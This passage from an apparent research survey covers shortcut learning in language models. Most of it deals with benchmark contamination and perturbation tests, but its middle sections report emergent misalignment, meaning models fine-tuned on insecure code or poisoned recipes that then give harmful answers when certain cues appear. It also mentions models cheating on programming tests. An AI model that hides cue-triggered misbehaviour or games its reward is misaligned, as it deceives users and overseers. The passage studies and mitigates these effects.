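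To look for the same effect outside their controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 and three open models factual questions. They measured how often the people, places and things in a question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. When they appeared together more often, the models reported higher confidence and gave the same answer more consistently. In the group with the most frequent co-occurrence, most detectors did barely better than chance on the two models that the researchers tested in full. But frequent co-occurrence may also reflect a true connection, so this is weaker evidence about spurious correlations than the experiment with invented people.

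### Reinforcement learning and needless searches

The agent that Yang and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning had to choose a tool as well as an answer. For a question x and a cue a, they measured the shortcut as

Δ = P(search | x, a) − P(search | x),

using mathematics problems, where a web search doesn't help. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had practiced on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. In separate runs, the factual questions carried one of three cues: the web index label, a tag reading "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer inside special tags.

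On school mathematics problems, Δ was 39.2 points for the index label, 20.1 for the reference tag and 9.5 for the answer tags. On harder problems, Δ was 19.9, 7.7 and 21.7 points, respectively. For agents trained without a cue, Δ never exceeded 1.8 points, so the training correlation caused most of the effect.

The code-like cues had little effect, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the agent's lack of progress in mathematics. Its accuracy there stayed between 45% and 50% during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. To test whether the code-like cues were simply poor cues, the researchers also swapped the two sets. Search-like cues on mathematics problems still produced no shortcut to running code. Code-like cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search well. A shortcut seems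 to need both a tool the agent can use and a cue that already suggests that tool. The evidence that skill matters is tentative because the study had only two tasks and one run per condition, and factual questions and mathematics differ in many other ways.

The researchers also varied how often the answer tags accompanied the search tool in training.

| Share of cue examples paired with search | Δ, harder problems (points) | Δ, school problems (points) |
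|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely vanished somewhere between 80% and 70%, which suggests a threshold. This result comes from a single cue, and the threshold could differ for other cues.

Ordinary rewards don't penalize this kind of shortcut because they depend only on the final answer, and an agent can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore had another model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one that wasn't. With this penalty, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of mathematics problems, with or without a cue, and was about as accurate as before.

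A model trained with reinforcement learning may also pick up several cues in turn. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked a model as it learned to refuse harmful requests. The model seemed to rely first on formatting and then on sensitive keywords. By then, the reward was so close to its maximum that little learning signal remained.

### Reasoning that gets worse as accuracy rises

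Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, checked eight datasets that test it and found strong shortcuts in four. They identified these shortcuts before training rather than planting them, so the logic of the experiment is similar to that of planting a correlation. In ExploreToM, a set of stories about people moving objects, 87% of the questions can be answered with two simple rules that ignore what anyone believes. One is to name the only room in the story or the one it emphasizes most, and the other is to name the last container mentioned.

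The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM and tested them on it and on Hi-ToM, which has questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. The table gives the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent.

| Training on ExploreToM | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Supervised | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 94.3 | 35.3 |
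| Reinforcement learning without it | 96.1 | 34.0 |

All three methods raised accuracy on ExploreToM, the training dataset, above 94% and lowered it on Hi-ToM by at least eight points. The drop shows that the rules learned from ExploreToM did not carry over to Hi-ToM. However, Hi-ToM is a flawed test of whether reasoning about beliefs transfers, because a different shortcut solves 95% of it.

Training on ExploreToM also made the written reasoning less logical. Language models acting as judges rated its logical consistency at 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 afterwards. Its rating for faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8, probably because a short answer based on the last container has little room for invented events. Training by the same method on OpenToM, where the researchers found no strong shortcut, raised the consistency rating from 4.2 to 8.3 and improved accuracy on two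 other datasets. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve written reasoning, but rewarding correct answers does not favor better reasoning when a shortcut earns the same reward.

### Emergent misalignment as shortcut learning

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

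Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this as a shortcut. The instructions for generating the insecure code described a malicious programmer who hides the flaws. Every training example therefore combined a task, writing insecure code, with a persona, that of someone with bad intentions. The model has no way to tell from these examples that it should learn only the task. Its response y to any prompt x depends on the personas p it might adopt:

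P(y | x) = Σ_p P(y | x, p) P(p | x).

If training raises the probability of the malicious persona for every prompt, the bad behavior will spread to other subjects.

Their method, GRASP, tests this account by blocking the persona during training. It assumes that the persona pushes the weights in nearly the same direction in every example, while the task's many parts push in different directions. The researchers first fine-tune a model normally. For each weight matrix that training adjusts, they find the strongest single direction of change, given by two unit vectors **u** and **v**. They then discard this model and train again from the start, removing that direction from each gradient g:

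g ← g − (**u**ᵀg**v**) **uv**ᵀ.

The model keeps whatever it already knew along this direction but can't easily add to it. The researchers prove that, with enough data, the match between this direction and the true persona direction (1 would be perfect) is at least about

1 − 2m / (a√r),

where m is the average size of the task's push, a is the persona's and r is the number of separate directions in the task. If the persona's push is five times as large and the task has 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9. If the persona's push is small, the formula guarantees nothing, and GRASP might block part of the task instead.

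The experiment used a coding model with 32 billion parameters and measured misalignment on eight general questions, each asked 100 times. The model was supposed to learn to write insecure code, so a high score in the last column means success.

| Training | Misaligned, coherent answers only (%) | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Insecure code on test tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
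| Blocking a direction found with labeled answers, two passes | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

GRASP eliminated the measured misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance, so the two are at least partly separable, as the shortcut account predicts. In a small model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5% without changing how well the model learned the advice.

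GRASP also partly prevented a political bias. After ordinary training on right-leaning financial posts from Reddit, a model's probability of giving right-leaning answers on other subjects rose from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose to 0.397. The quality of the model's financial advice fell from 1.69 on a five-point scale to 0.77 after ordinary training and 0.99 after training with GRASP.

To support their account, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who kept the insecure code but had users request it for teaching purposes, and found no emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) has since reported emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 trained on the same educational data, if the test prompts contain cues from the training prompts. The change of persona therefore had not removed the bad behavior under all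 conditions. A score of zero on general questions, including GRASP's, may likewise miss misalignment that appears only with a cue.

Dubiński and colleagues also planted their own correlation by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user described being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, which shows that the bad behavior had spread beyond recipes while staying linked to the sea.

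Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of general questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training data was insecure code. The ordinary conversations had taught the model when to behave well but had not removed what it learned from the code.

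### Inoculation prompting

If a model can link a behavior to a context by accident, researchers may be able to create such a link on purpose. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training data that asks for an unwanted trait, then omit the instruction at test time. *Inoculation Prompting* describes training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English at test time but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals instead reduced the capitals but not the Spanish.

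The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. In the cross-entropy calculation used earlier, each item pushes on the weights in proportion to 1 − p. If Spanish has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the instruction reduces the push toward Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05. This fits GRASP's assumption that a persona leaves a strong trace in the weights because it is unexpected.

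The prompt's wording matters, as this explanation predicts. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the insecure code. A prompt that mentioned a subtle error in the code also worked, but a closely matched placebo that left out the error did not.

In a further test, the researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish and one named Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than an instruction to use capitals. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in experiments on emergent misalignment, inoculation prompts often failed to produce the unwanted trait before training, perhaps because the model refused. It cites a finding by Wichers and colleagues that prompts tend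 to inoculate better when they produce the trait more strongly.

Dubiński and colleagues found that, after inoculation, misalignment returned under prompts similar in form to the training prompt, including harmless ones and some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model trained on its own responses or on examples with written reasoning. The model may have learned a shortcut, responding more to a prompt's form than to what it asks for. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) links the return of a trait to how closely the model's internal state under a new prompt resembles its state under the training prompt.

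*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a remedy similar to adding counterexamples. Training examples with the unwanted trait get the inoculation prompt, while clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or negated versions of the inoculation prompt. The negated prompt therefore appears with good behavior during training, and fewer prompts trigger the trait afterwards.

Another approach is to use an artificial label in place of ordinary words. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), prompts containing a special quarantine token still brought back misalignment when the researchers negated them, and prompts with English synonyms for the token often did too. The effect's strength varied widely between training runs. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) instead uses a trained label. In one model, none of 1,040 typed prompts could reproduce the label's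 internal state. Training with the label reduced cheating on programming tests in two of three models, but some typed descriptions of the cheating still brought it back. On another task, models trained this way agreed with wrong answers more often than models trained with an ordinary inoculation prompt.

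## Old and newly written test items: shortcuts or recalled benchmarks?

Researchers who plant a correlation know what a model was trained on, but those who use a published benchmark such as MNLI usually don't. A large language model's training text may include the test items, so a correct answer could come from recall instead of a shortcut. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to distinguish recall from shortcuts by damaging test items, searching training text for them and testing models on new ones.

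### Success on damaged items

The usual way to damage an item is to delete every word of one class, such as nouns. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) found that fine-tuned BERT still scored 69.8% on MNLI without nouns, down from 83.7%. BERT correctly labeled one pair a contradiction even though the premise had become "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a".

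If a model answers damaged test items correctly because it recalls them, it should do best on items that appeared in its training text, especially on the benchmarks most likely to have leaked. If it relies on shortcuts instead, it should do best on items whose label can be guessed from the hypothesis alone, until the damage removes the cue words.

The remaining words can also support a real inference, since "not all are" conflicts with "every single is". Or a model may guess the missing words. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, hid one noun in sentences that had already lost their other nouns. RoBERTa guessed the hidden noun 14.7% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the rest of the sentence was intact.

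Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested fine-tuned encoders (models such as BERT and RoBERTa) and eight large models. They ran four of the large models themselves: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 3. They used the other four, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, through a hosting service. All but Grok 4.7 had to answer without reasoning first.

### Retention and answer bias

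Systems with different scores on undamaged items are hard to compare by accuracy alone. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore calculate retention, the share of above-chance performance that a system keeps:

R = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (clean score − chance).

Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 87.8% on undamaged MNLI items and 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3% with three labels, so

R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) ≈ 72.

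A retention of 100 means no loss, and 0 means a fall to chance.

Damaging test items also makes large models favor one answer. When nouns were removed from MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them, compared with 52% of undamaged items. Muse Glimmer gave one answer to 96% of the items without nouns. Part of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from answer bias rather than missing information.

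To remove this bias, the researchers recentre the scores. For each kind of damage, they take the model's average score for each answer over all items and subtract it from that answer's score on every item:

s′(item, answer) = s(item, answer) − average of s(answer).

Suppose a model's average log-probabilities are −0.2 for "neutral", −2.0 for "entailment" and −2.5 for "contradiction" (invented figures). On one item the scores are −0.4, −1.5 and −2.9, so the model answers "neutral". Recentring subtracts each label's average from its score, which gives −0.2, +0.5 and −0.4. The answer becomes "entailment", the only label that scored above its average. Recentring can be done without knowing the correct answers.

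Recentring raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retention on MNLI without nouns from 22% to 49%. The corrected figure measures how much information about the right label remains in the model's scores, not the answers a user would get. It also treats every overall drift toward one answer as bias, though a drift toward "neutral" could be sensible when much of the premise is missing.

### MNLI and ANLI without nouns

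The table shows accuracy on undamaged items and retention without nouns, both in percent. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds. RoBERTa is the base version for MNLI and the large version for ANLI.

| System | MNLI, undamaged | MNLI, retention | ANLI, undamaged | ANLI, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
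| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, the dataset whose writers tried to fool a model. The MNLI range is 47–72% without Mistral Large 3, which kept 36% but supplied no answer scores to recentre. Size made little difference, since the two OLMo 3 models kept 68% and 70% on MNLI.

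RoBERTa kept the most accuracy on damaged MNLI test items. It learned the task from MNLI's training items, not the test items, so a model can do well on damaged test items without recalling the originals.

The gap between the datasets doesn't by itself prove that cues are responsible. ANLI's passages are longer, so removing nouns deletes about 28 words from an average first-round ANLI item but only about eight from an MNLI item, according to the word counts in *NLI Data Sanity Check*. The ANLI figures are also based on small margins above chance. OLMo 3 7B scores only 18 points above chance on undamaged ANLI items, so its 14% retention amounts to about 2.5 points.

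Fine-tuned and prompted models differed in how they adapted to text with the nouns removed. RoBERTa's score on MNLI without nouns rose from 72.8% to 77.7% when its training data also had no nouns. The OLMo 3 models did not consistently score higher with five noun-free examples in the prompt than with five ordinary ones.

### Three checks for contamination

The first check for recall was to hide a content word in each item and ask Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. In tasks with two sentences, the model was right 43–70% of the time, but this could overstate recall because the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence, where the model could copy it. When the researchers hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%. MNLI's rate was not unusually high, at 29.0% compared with 34.0% for the first round of ANLI.

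The second check, Min-K%++, looks for text that a model finds unusually easy to predict. It builds on Min-K%, a method from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), which assumes that unseen text is more likely to contain a few very improbable words. Min-K%++, as *PDR* (2026) explains, first adjusts each word's log-probability for its position:

z = (log p(word) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities at that position. A word with a log-probability of −7, where the mean is −3 and the standard deviation 2, gets a z of −2. The text's score is the average of its lowest z values, and a higher score suggests that the model has seen the text.

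For OLMo 3 32B, the first two rounds of ANLI scored highest, at −1.07 and −1.03, compared with −1.88 for MNLI. The ANLI passages in these rounds come from Wikipedia, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the scores to familiarity with Wikipedia rather than with the benchmark. Qwen3.8-27B did not show this pattern.

However, Min-K%++ is poor at detecting training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on OLMo 2, whose training data are public, using training and unseen texts matched in vocabulary and, where possible, in quality and date. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. Min-K%++ reached 0.56 overall and 0.51 on pre-training text, and its AUC changed by up to 0.16 without this matching. MNLI's unremarkable score is therefore weak evidence that the models had not seen it.

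For the third check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis directly searched OLMo 2's pre-training data for two sequences of 13 tokens (words or parts of words) from each premise and hypothesis. They used the engine from *Infini-gram* (2024), which can count word sequences of any length in very large collections of text.

| Dataset | Premises found (%) | Long hypotheses found |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 21 | 18 of 448 |
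| ANLI, round 1 | 72 | 10 of 273 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 71 | 5 of 218 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 34 | 3 of 228 |

ANLI's premises appear more often than MNLI's, yet models keep less of their performance on ANLI. Within each dataset, the researchers also compared items whose premises were found with the other items. Of 80 comparisons across models, datasets and kinds of damage, seven had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, when about four would be expected to by chance. The differences went in both directions and averaged −0.8 points.

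This result shows that familiar premises don't help, but a premise alone contains neither the question nor the answer. Testing for recall of complete items would require looking at the hypotheses, and the search found too few hypotheses to compare.

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, reached a similar conclusion with undamaged items. They trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and searched the training data for eight-token sequences from each test item. Overlap gave the models almost no advantage on MNLI or SNLI. For HANS, they found almost no overlap.

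### What a search for exact copies misses

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched OLMo 2's pre-training data because an index for OLMo 3 was not yet available, so their counts are a lower bound. The search also left out mid-training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), 5 billion of the 100 billion tokens in that stage come from Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions. The original version of Flan, by Wei and colleagues, included MNLI, SNLI, RTE and ANLI. The developers reused a subset of Flan from OLMo 2, which they had filtered by removing documents that overlapped with their own evaluation tasks (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025), so inference items may have remained.

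OLMo 3 may therefore have been trained on labeled inference examples, even in the "base" versions that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used. If those examples came from MNLI's training set, the model would have learned MNLI's cues from them, as RoBERTa did during fine-tuning, without seeing the test items.

Reworded copies of test items can also go undetected. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched OLMo 3's data for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these copies.

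Training on reworded copies of benchmark items can help a model with items it has never seen. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. It didn't rise on a related benchmark, although OLMo 3 was close to chance there from the start. A model can thus learn to solve one benchmark's items without recalling any of them, and this skill need not depend on a single cue. They did not study natural language inference.

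### Items that the hypothesis gives away

To test the shortcut explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis divided MNLI's test items into easy and hard ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. They counted an item as easy if a simple hypothesis-only classifier labeled it correctly, which it did for 54.3% of the items. They then compared how much accuracy the large models lost on each group.

OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones when the nouns were removed, 10.2 points less when the words were shuffled and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B followed the same pattern, though for Qwen3.8-27B the difference with nouns removed was only 2.0 points.

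The advantage reversed when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs. Easy items then lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than hard ones in these three models. This form of damage removes "not", "no" and "never", which are strong cues for contradiction in MNLI.

The shortcut explanation predicts this reversal, but deleting "not" also changes a sentence's meaning. If many easy items contain a negation, deleting it should lower accuracy on them even for a model that reads both sentences. The test without premises avoids this problem, because a model can't judge how two sentences relate from the hypothesis alone. In that test, OLMo 3 32B kept 39% of its above-chance performance, an accuracy of about 55%, which is close to the simple classifier's.

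The other models fit the prediction less well. Muse Glimmer had the advantage on easy items only when the words were shuffled or the verbs were missing, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only when the premise was missing. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference. When the nouns were missing, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones, the opposite of the prediction. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis can't rule out that these hosted models memorized MNLI. They also suggest that the models may use other cues, such as word overlap.

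### The 368 new items

New test items avoid the uncertainty about training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia articles and news summaries written after September 1, 2026, and dropped any that shared a 13-token sequence with OLMo 2's pre-training data. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not among the models tested, then wrote a hypothesis for each label in two styles. For the MNLI style, they received MNLI's instructions to its writers and some of its training pairs as examples. For the cue-free style, their instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

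Fourteen volunteers judged the pairs without seeing the intended labels. The researchers kept a pair only if every label it received matched the intended one and nobody had flagged a problem. This left 168 MNLI-style and 148 cue-free items. The other 52 items each pair a sentence from the first version of a Wikipedia article with one from the current version, and the researchers report no separate results for them.

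Most items received only one label, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. When several people judged the same item, they agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Dropping disputed pairs also makes the set easier than MNLI.

The two styles differ in their cues, as intended. Negation words occur in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and none of the cue-free ones. The classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the cue-free ones, so the second set still contains some cues. It may contain others that this classifier can't detect. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had three language models write hypotheses for SNLI's premises. Given only the hypotheses, BERT labeled 86–96% of them correctly, compared with 72% of those written by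 people. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

The table shows retention on the new items in percent.

| Model | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
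| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free items. With only nouns and verbs left, the seven models that took this test kept more on the cue-free items. Within the MNLI-style set, removing nouns lowered accuracy by 11 to 28 points less on items that the classifier could solve from the hypothesis alone than on the other items. The hosted models and Grok 4.7 also showed this effect, although most of them had not shown it on MNLI.

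The models had never seen the newly written items, so recall can't explain the results on them. Every model also had higher retention on the new MNLI-style items than on MNLI itself, at 75% compared with 70% for OLMo 3 32B and 52% compared with 36% for Mistral Large 3. If recall had helped on MNLI, retention should have been lower on the new items. The comparison could still hide a small contribution from recall, because the new items are easier and contain more cues.

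The difference between the two styles is less certain for individual models because there are so few items. Its standard error is roughly eight points when nouns are removed, so the four-point difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro could easily be chance. The differences of 18 to 25 points for Qwen3.8-27B and the OLMo 3 models are less likely to be. The agreement among eight models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same items. The styles differ in other ways too (cue-free hypotheses are longer), and models may be more practiced at MNLI's style, though practice alone would not explain why the order of the two styles reverses when only nouns and verbs remain.

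The models scored 93–98% on undamaged cue-free items. The leftover cues can't explain this, since the classifier that relied on them reached only 41.9%. The models can therefore draw these inferences without the usual cues or anything to recall. A model that succeeds on damaged MNLI items by using cues may still work out the answer when the sentences are intact.

### Reasoning models and answers from knowledge

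With nouns removed, Grok 4.7 kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Every other system kept more than 1.5 times as much on MNLI as on ANLI. One explanation is that reasoning helps a model use the remaining evidence. But the figures come from a small sample with no correction for answer bias, and Grok 4.7 did show the shortcut pattern on the new MNLI-style items.

Success on damaged input can also come from general knowledge. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies passages of evidence. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the wording offers little help. Without any evidence, five large models still kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, measured by AUC, compared with 26–51% on MNLI without the premise. With the evidence reduced to nouns and verbs,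 they kept 83–96% on BioASQ, compared with 38–47% on MNLI.

Knowledge may also contribute to the ANLI results. Without the premise, GPT-4o kept 37% of its above-chance performance on ANLI, compared with 26% on MNLI. It also did better on ANLI without the premise than with the nouns removed from both premise and hypothesis. Many ANLI hypotheses are about subjects from Wikipedia, so a model may be able to judge them from what it already knows if the names are left in.

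A model can know a fact without having seen the test item that asks for it. Some BioASQ questions are newer than the training data of some of the models. On questions that ask for a specific fact, the models depended on the evidence about as much for new questions as for old ones, so they had probably learned the biomedical facts from other texts.

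## Altered and unpublished problems: recalled answers or reasoning?

Researchers can rule out recall by writing new test items, or by altering a published problem and comparing a model's answers to the two versions. The second method needs no access to the training data, and researchers can make new edits whenever a model may have seen the old ones.

### What an edit should change

In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) make two new versions of a school mathematics problem. The original asks for the average number of pages per book in a 12-inch stack of six books, with 80 pages to the inch. The answer is 12 × 80 / 6 = 160. The first new version changes the wording and the owner of the books but keeps the numbers, so the answer is still 160. The second also changes the numbers, to 15 inches, 90 pages per inch and five notebooks, so the answer becomes 270.

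A model that works out the answer should get both versions right, while one that recalls it should still give 160 when the numbers change, provided it recognizes the problem. A third kind of model might follow a fixed routine, such as multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third. The extra version in the last column of the table would expose this routine because it gives the same facts in a different order (six books, 12 inches, 80 pages).

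| How the model answers | Original | Reworded | New numbers | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works it out | 160 | 160 | 270 | 160 |
| Recalls the answer from the exact wording | 160 | no stored answer | no stored answer | no stored answer |
| Recalls the answer from the gist | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Multiplies the first two numbers, divides by the third | 160 | 160 | 270 | 0.9 |

A model could therefore answer the reworded problem correctly by recalling the answer, and the one with changed numbers by using a shortcut.

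In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The models were derived from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length. For each model, they kept only the problems it had solved at least once in ten tries without writing any reasoning, because recall is most plausible for those problems. They then either changed one number or reworded the problem. The table gives the English results in percent.

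| Model size | Old answer after a number change: no reasoning | Old answer after a number change: with reasoning | Correct after rewording: no reasoning | Correct after rewording: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31 | 25 | 70 | 100 |
| 14B | 27 | 16 | 86 | 100 |
| 32B | 32 | 20 | 81 | 99 |

The models sometimes gave the old answer when it was no longer right, which is a sign of recall. But these figures overstate recall, because about 10% of the number changes left the answer the same, and with ten tries per problem a model can match the old answer by chance. The drop after rewording is also ambiguous, because the researchers selected problems that the models had just solved and should expect some failures on a second attempt even with the original wording.

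### GSM-Symbolic and newer models

GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in 2024, made this kind of test well known. It consists of 100 templates based on problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. As *LPDS* (2026) explains, each template has slots for names and numbers, limits on the values that can fill them, and a step-by-step solution. A program can therefore produce many versions of a problem and calculate the answer to each.

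Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. They also found that adding a single irrelevant clause could reduce accuracy by up to 65%. The second result concerns distraction more than recall, since a model could work out every answer rather than recalling it and still use a number it should have ignored.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the first comparison. The table shows six of the models, with accuracy in percent.

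| Model | 2024 study: originals | 2024 study: new versions | Rerun: originals | Rerun: new versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 50.0 | 25.6 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 60.0 | 39.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 36.0 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 86.0 | 82.6 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 82.5 | 91.0 | 88.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B (instruction-tuned) | 92.0 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 87.6 |

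In the rerun, Gemma 7B's 24-point drop almost disappeared, while Phi-2's grew to 20 points. In the 2024 figures, Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned variant have the same score on the new versions, so one of those scores may be a mistake.

All 15 small open models in the rerun, including these six, were less accurate on the new versions, by 5.4 points on average. Recall of the originals would explain this, but the pattern could also arise if the originals are slightly easier than their variants, since all the models answered the same 100 original problems. For the best models the drop is only two or three points, about the standard error for a test of 100 problems.

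Later results depend on the strength of the model. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.9% on GSM-Symbolic, 70.7% after training on worked solutions, and 79.6% after training that focused on the logical relations in a problem. Qwen3-4B reached 78.4% with the same method. All these models still did better on GSM8K itself. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied several kinds of edit to the 100 problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. Irrelevant context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o mini, and stronger models mostly handled changes in wording and format.

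Harder problems can still expose weaknesses. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) edited olympiad-style problems without changing the answers. Some edits renamed variables, moved the mathematics to a new setting, or added typos and irrelevant facts. Experts also made edits that exploit mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions. Some of these changes lowered the accuracy of frontier models. The published examples were selected, so they show that such failures occur but not how common they are.

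### Riddles without a trick

A riddle's form can act as a cue because it suggests that the answer will involve a trick. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the explanation is that Monday is three days after Friday.

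The researchers gave the 60 items to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the look-alikes. A hundred adults, who answered six items each, averaged 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the look-alikes.

To measure recall, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The last column shows how many riddles each model completed almost exactly. All figures are percentages.

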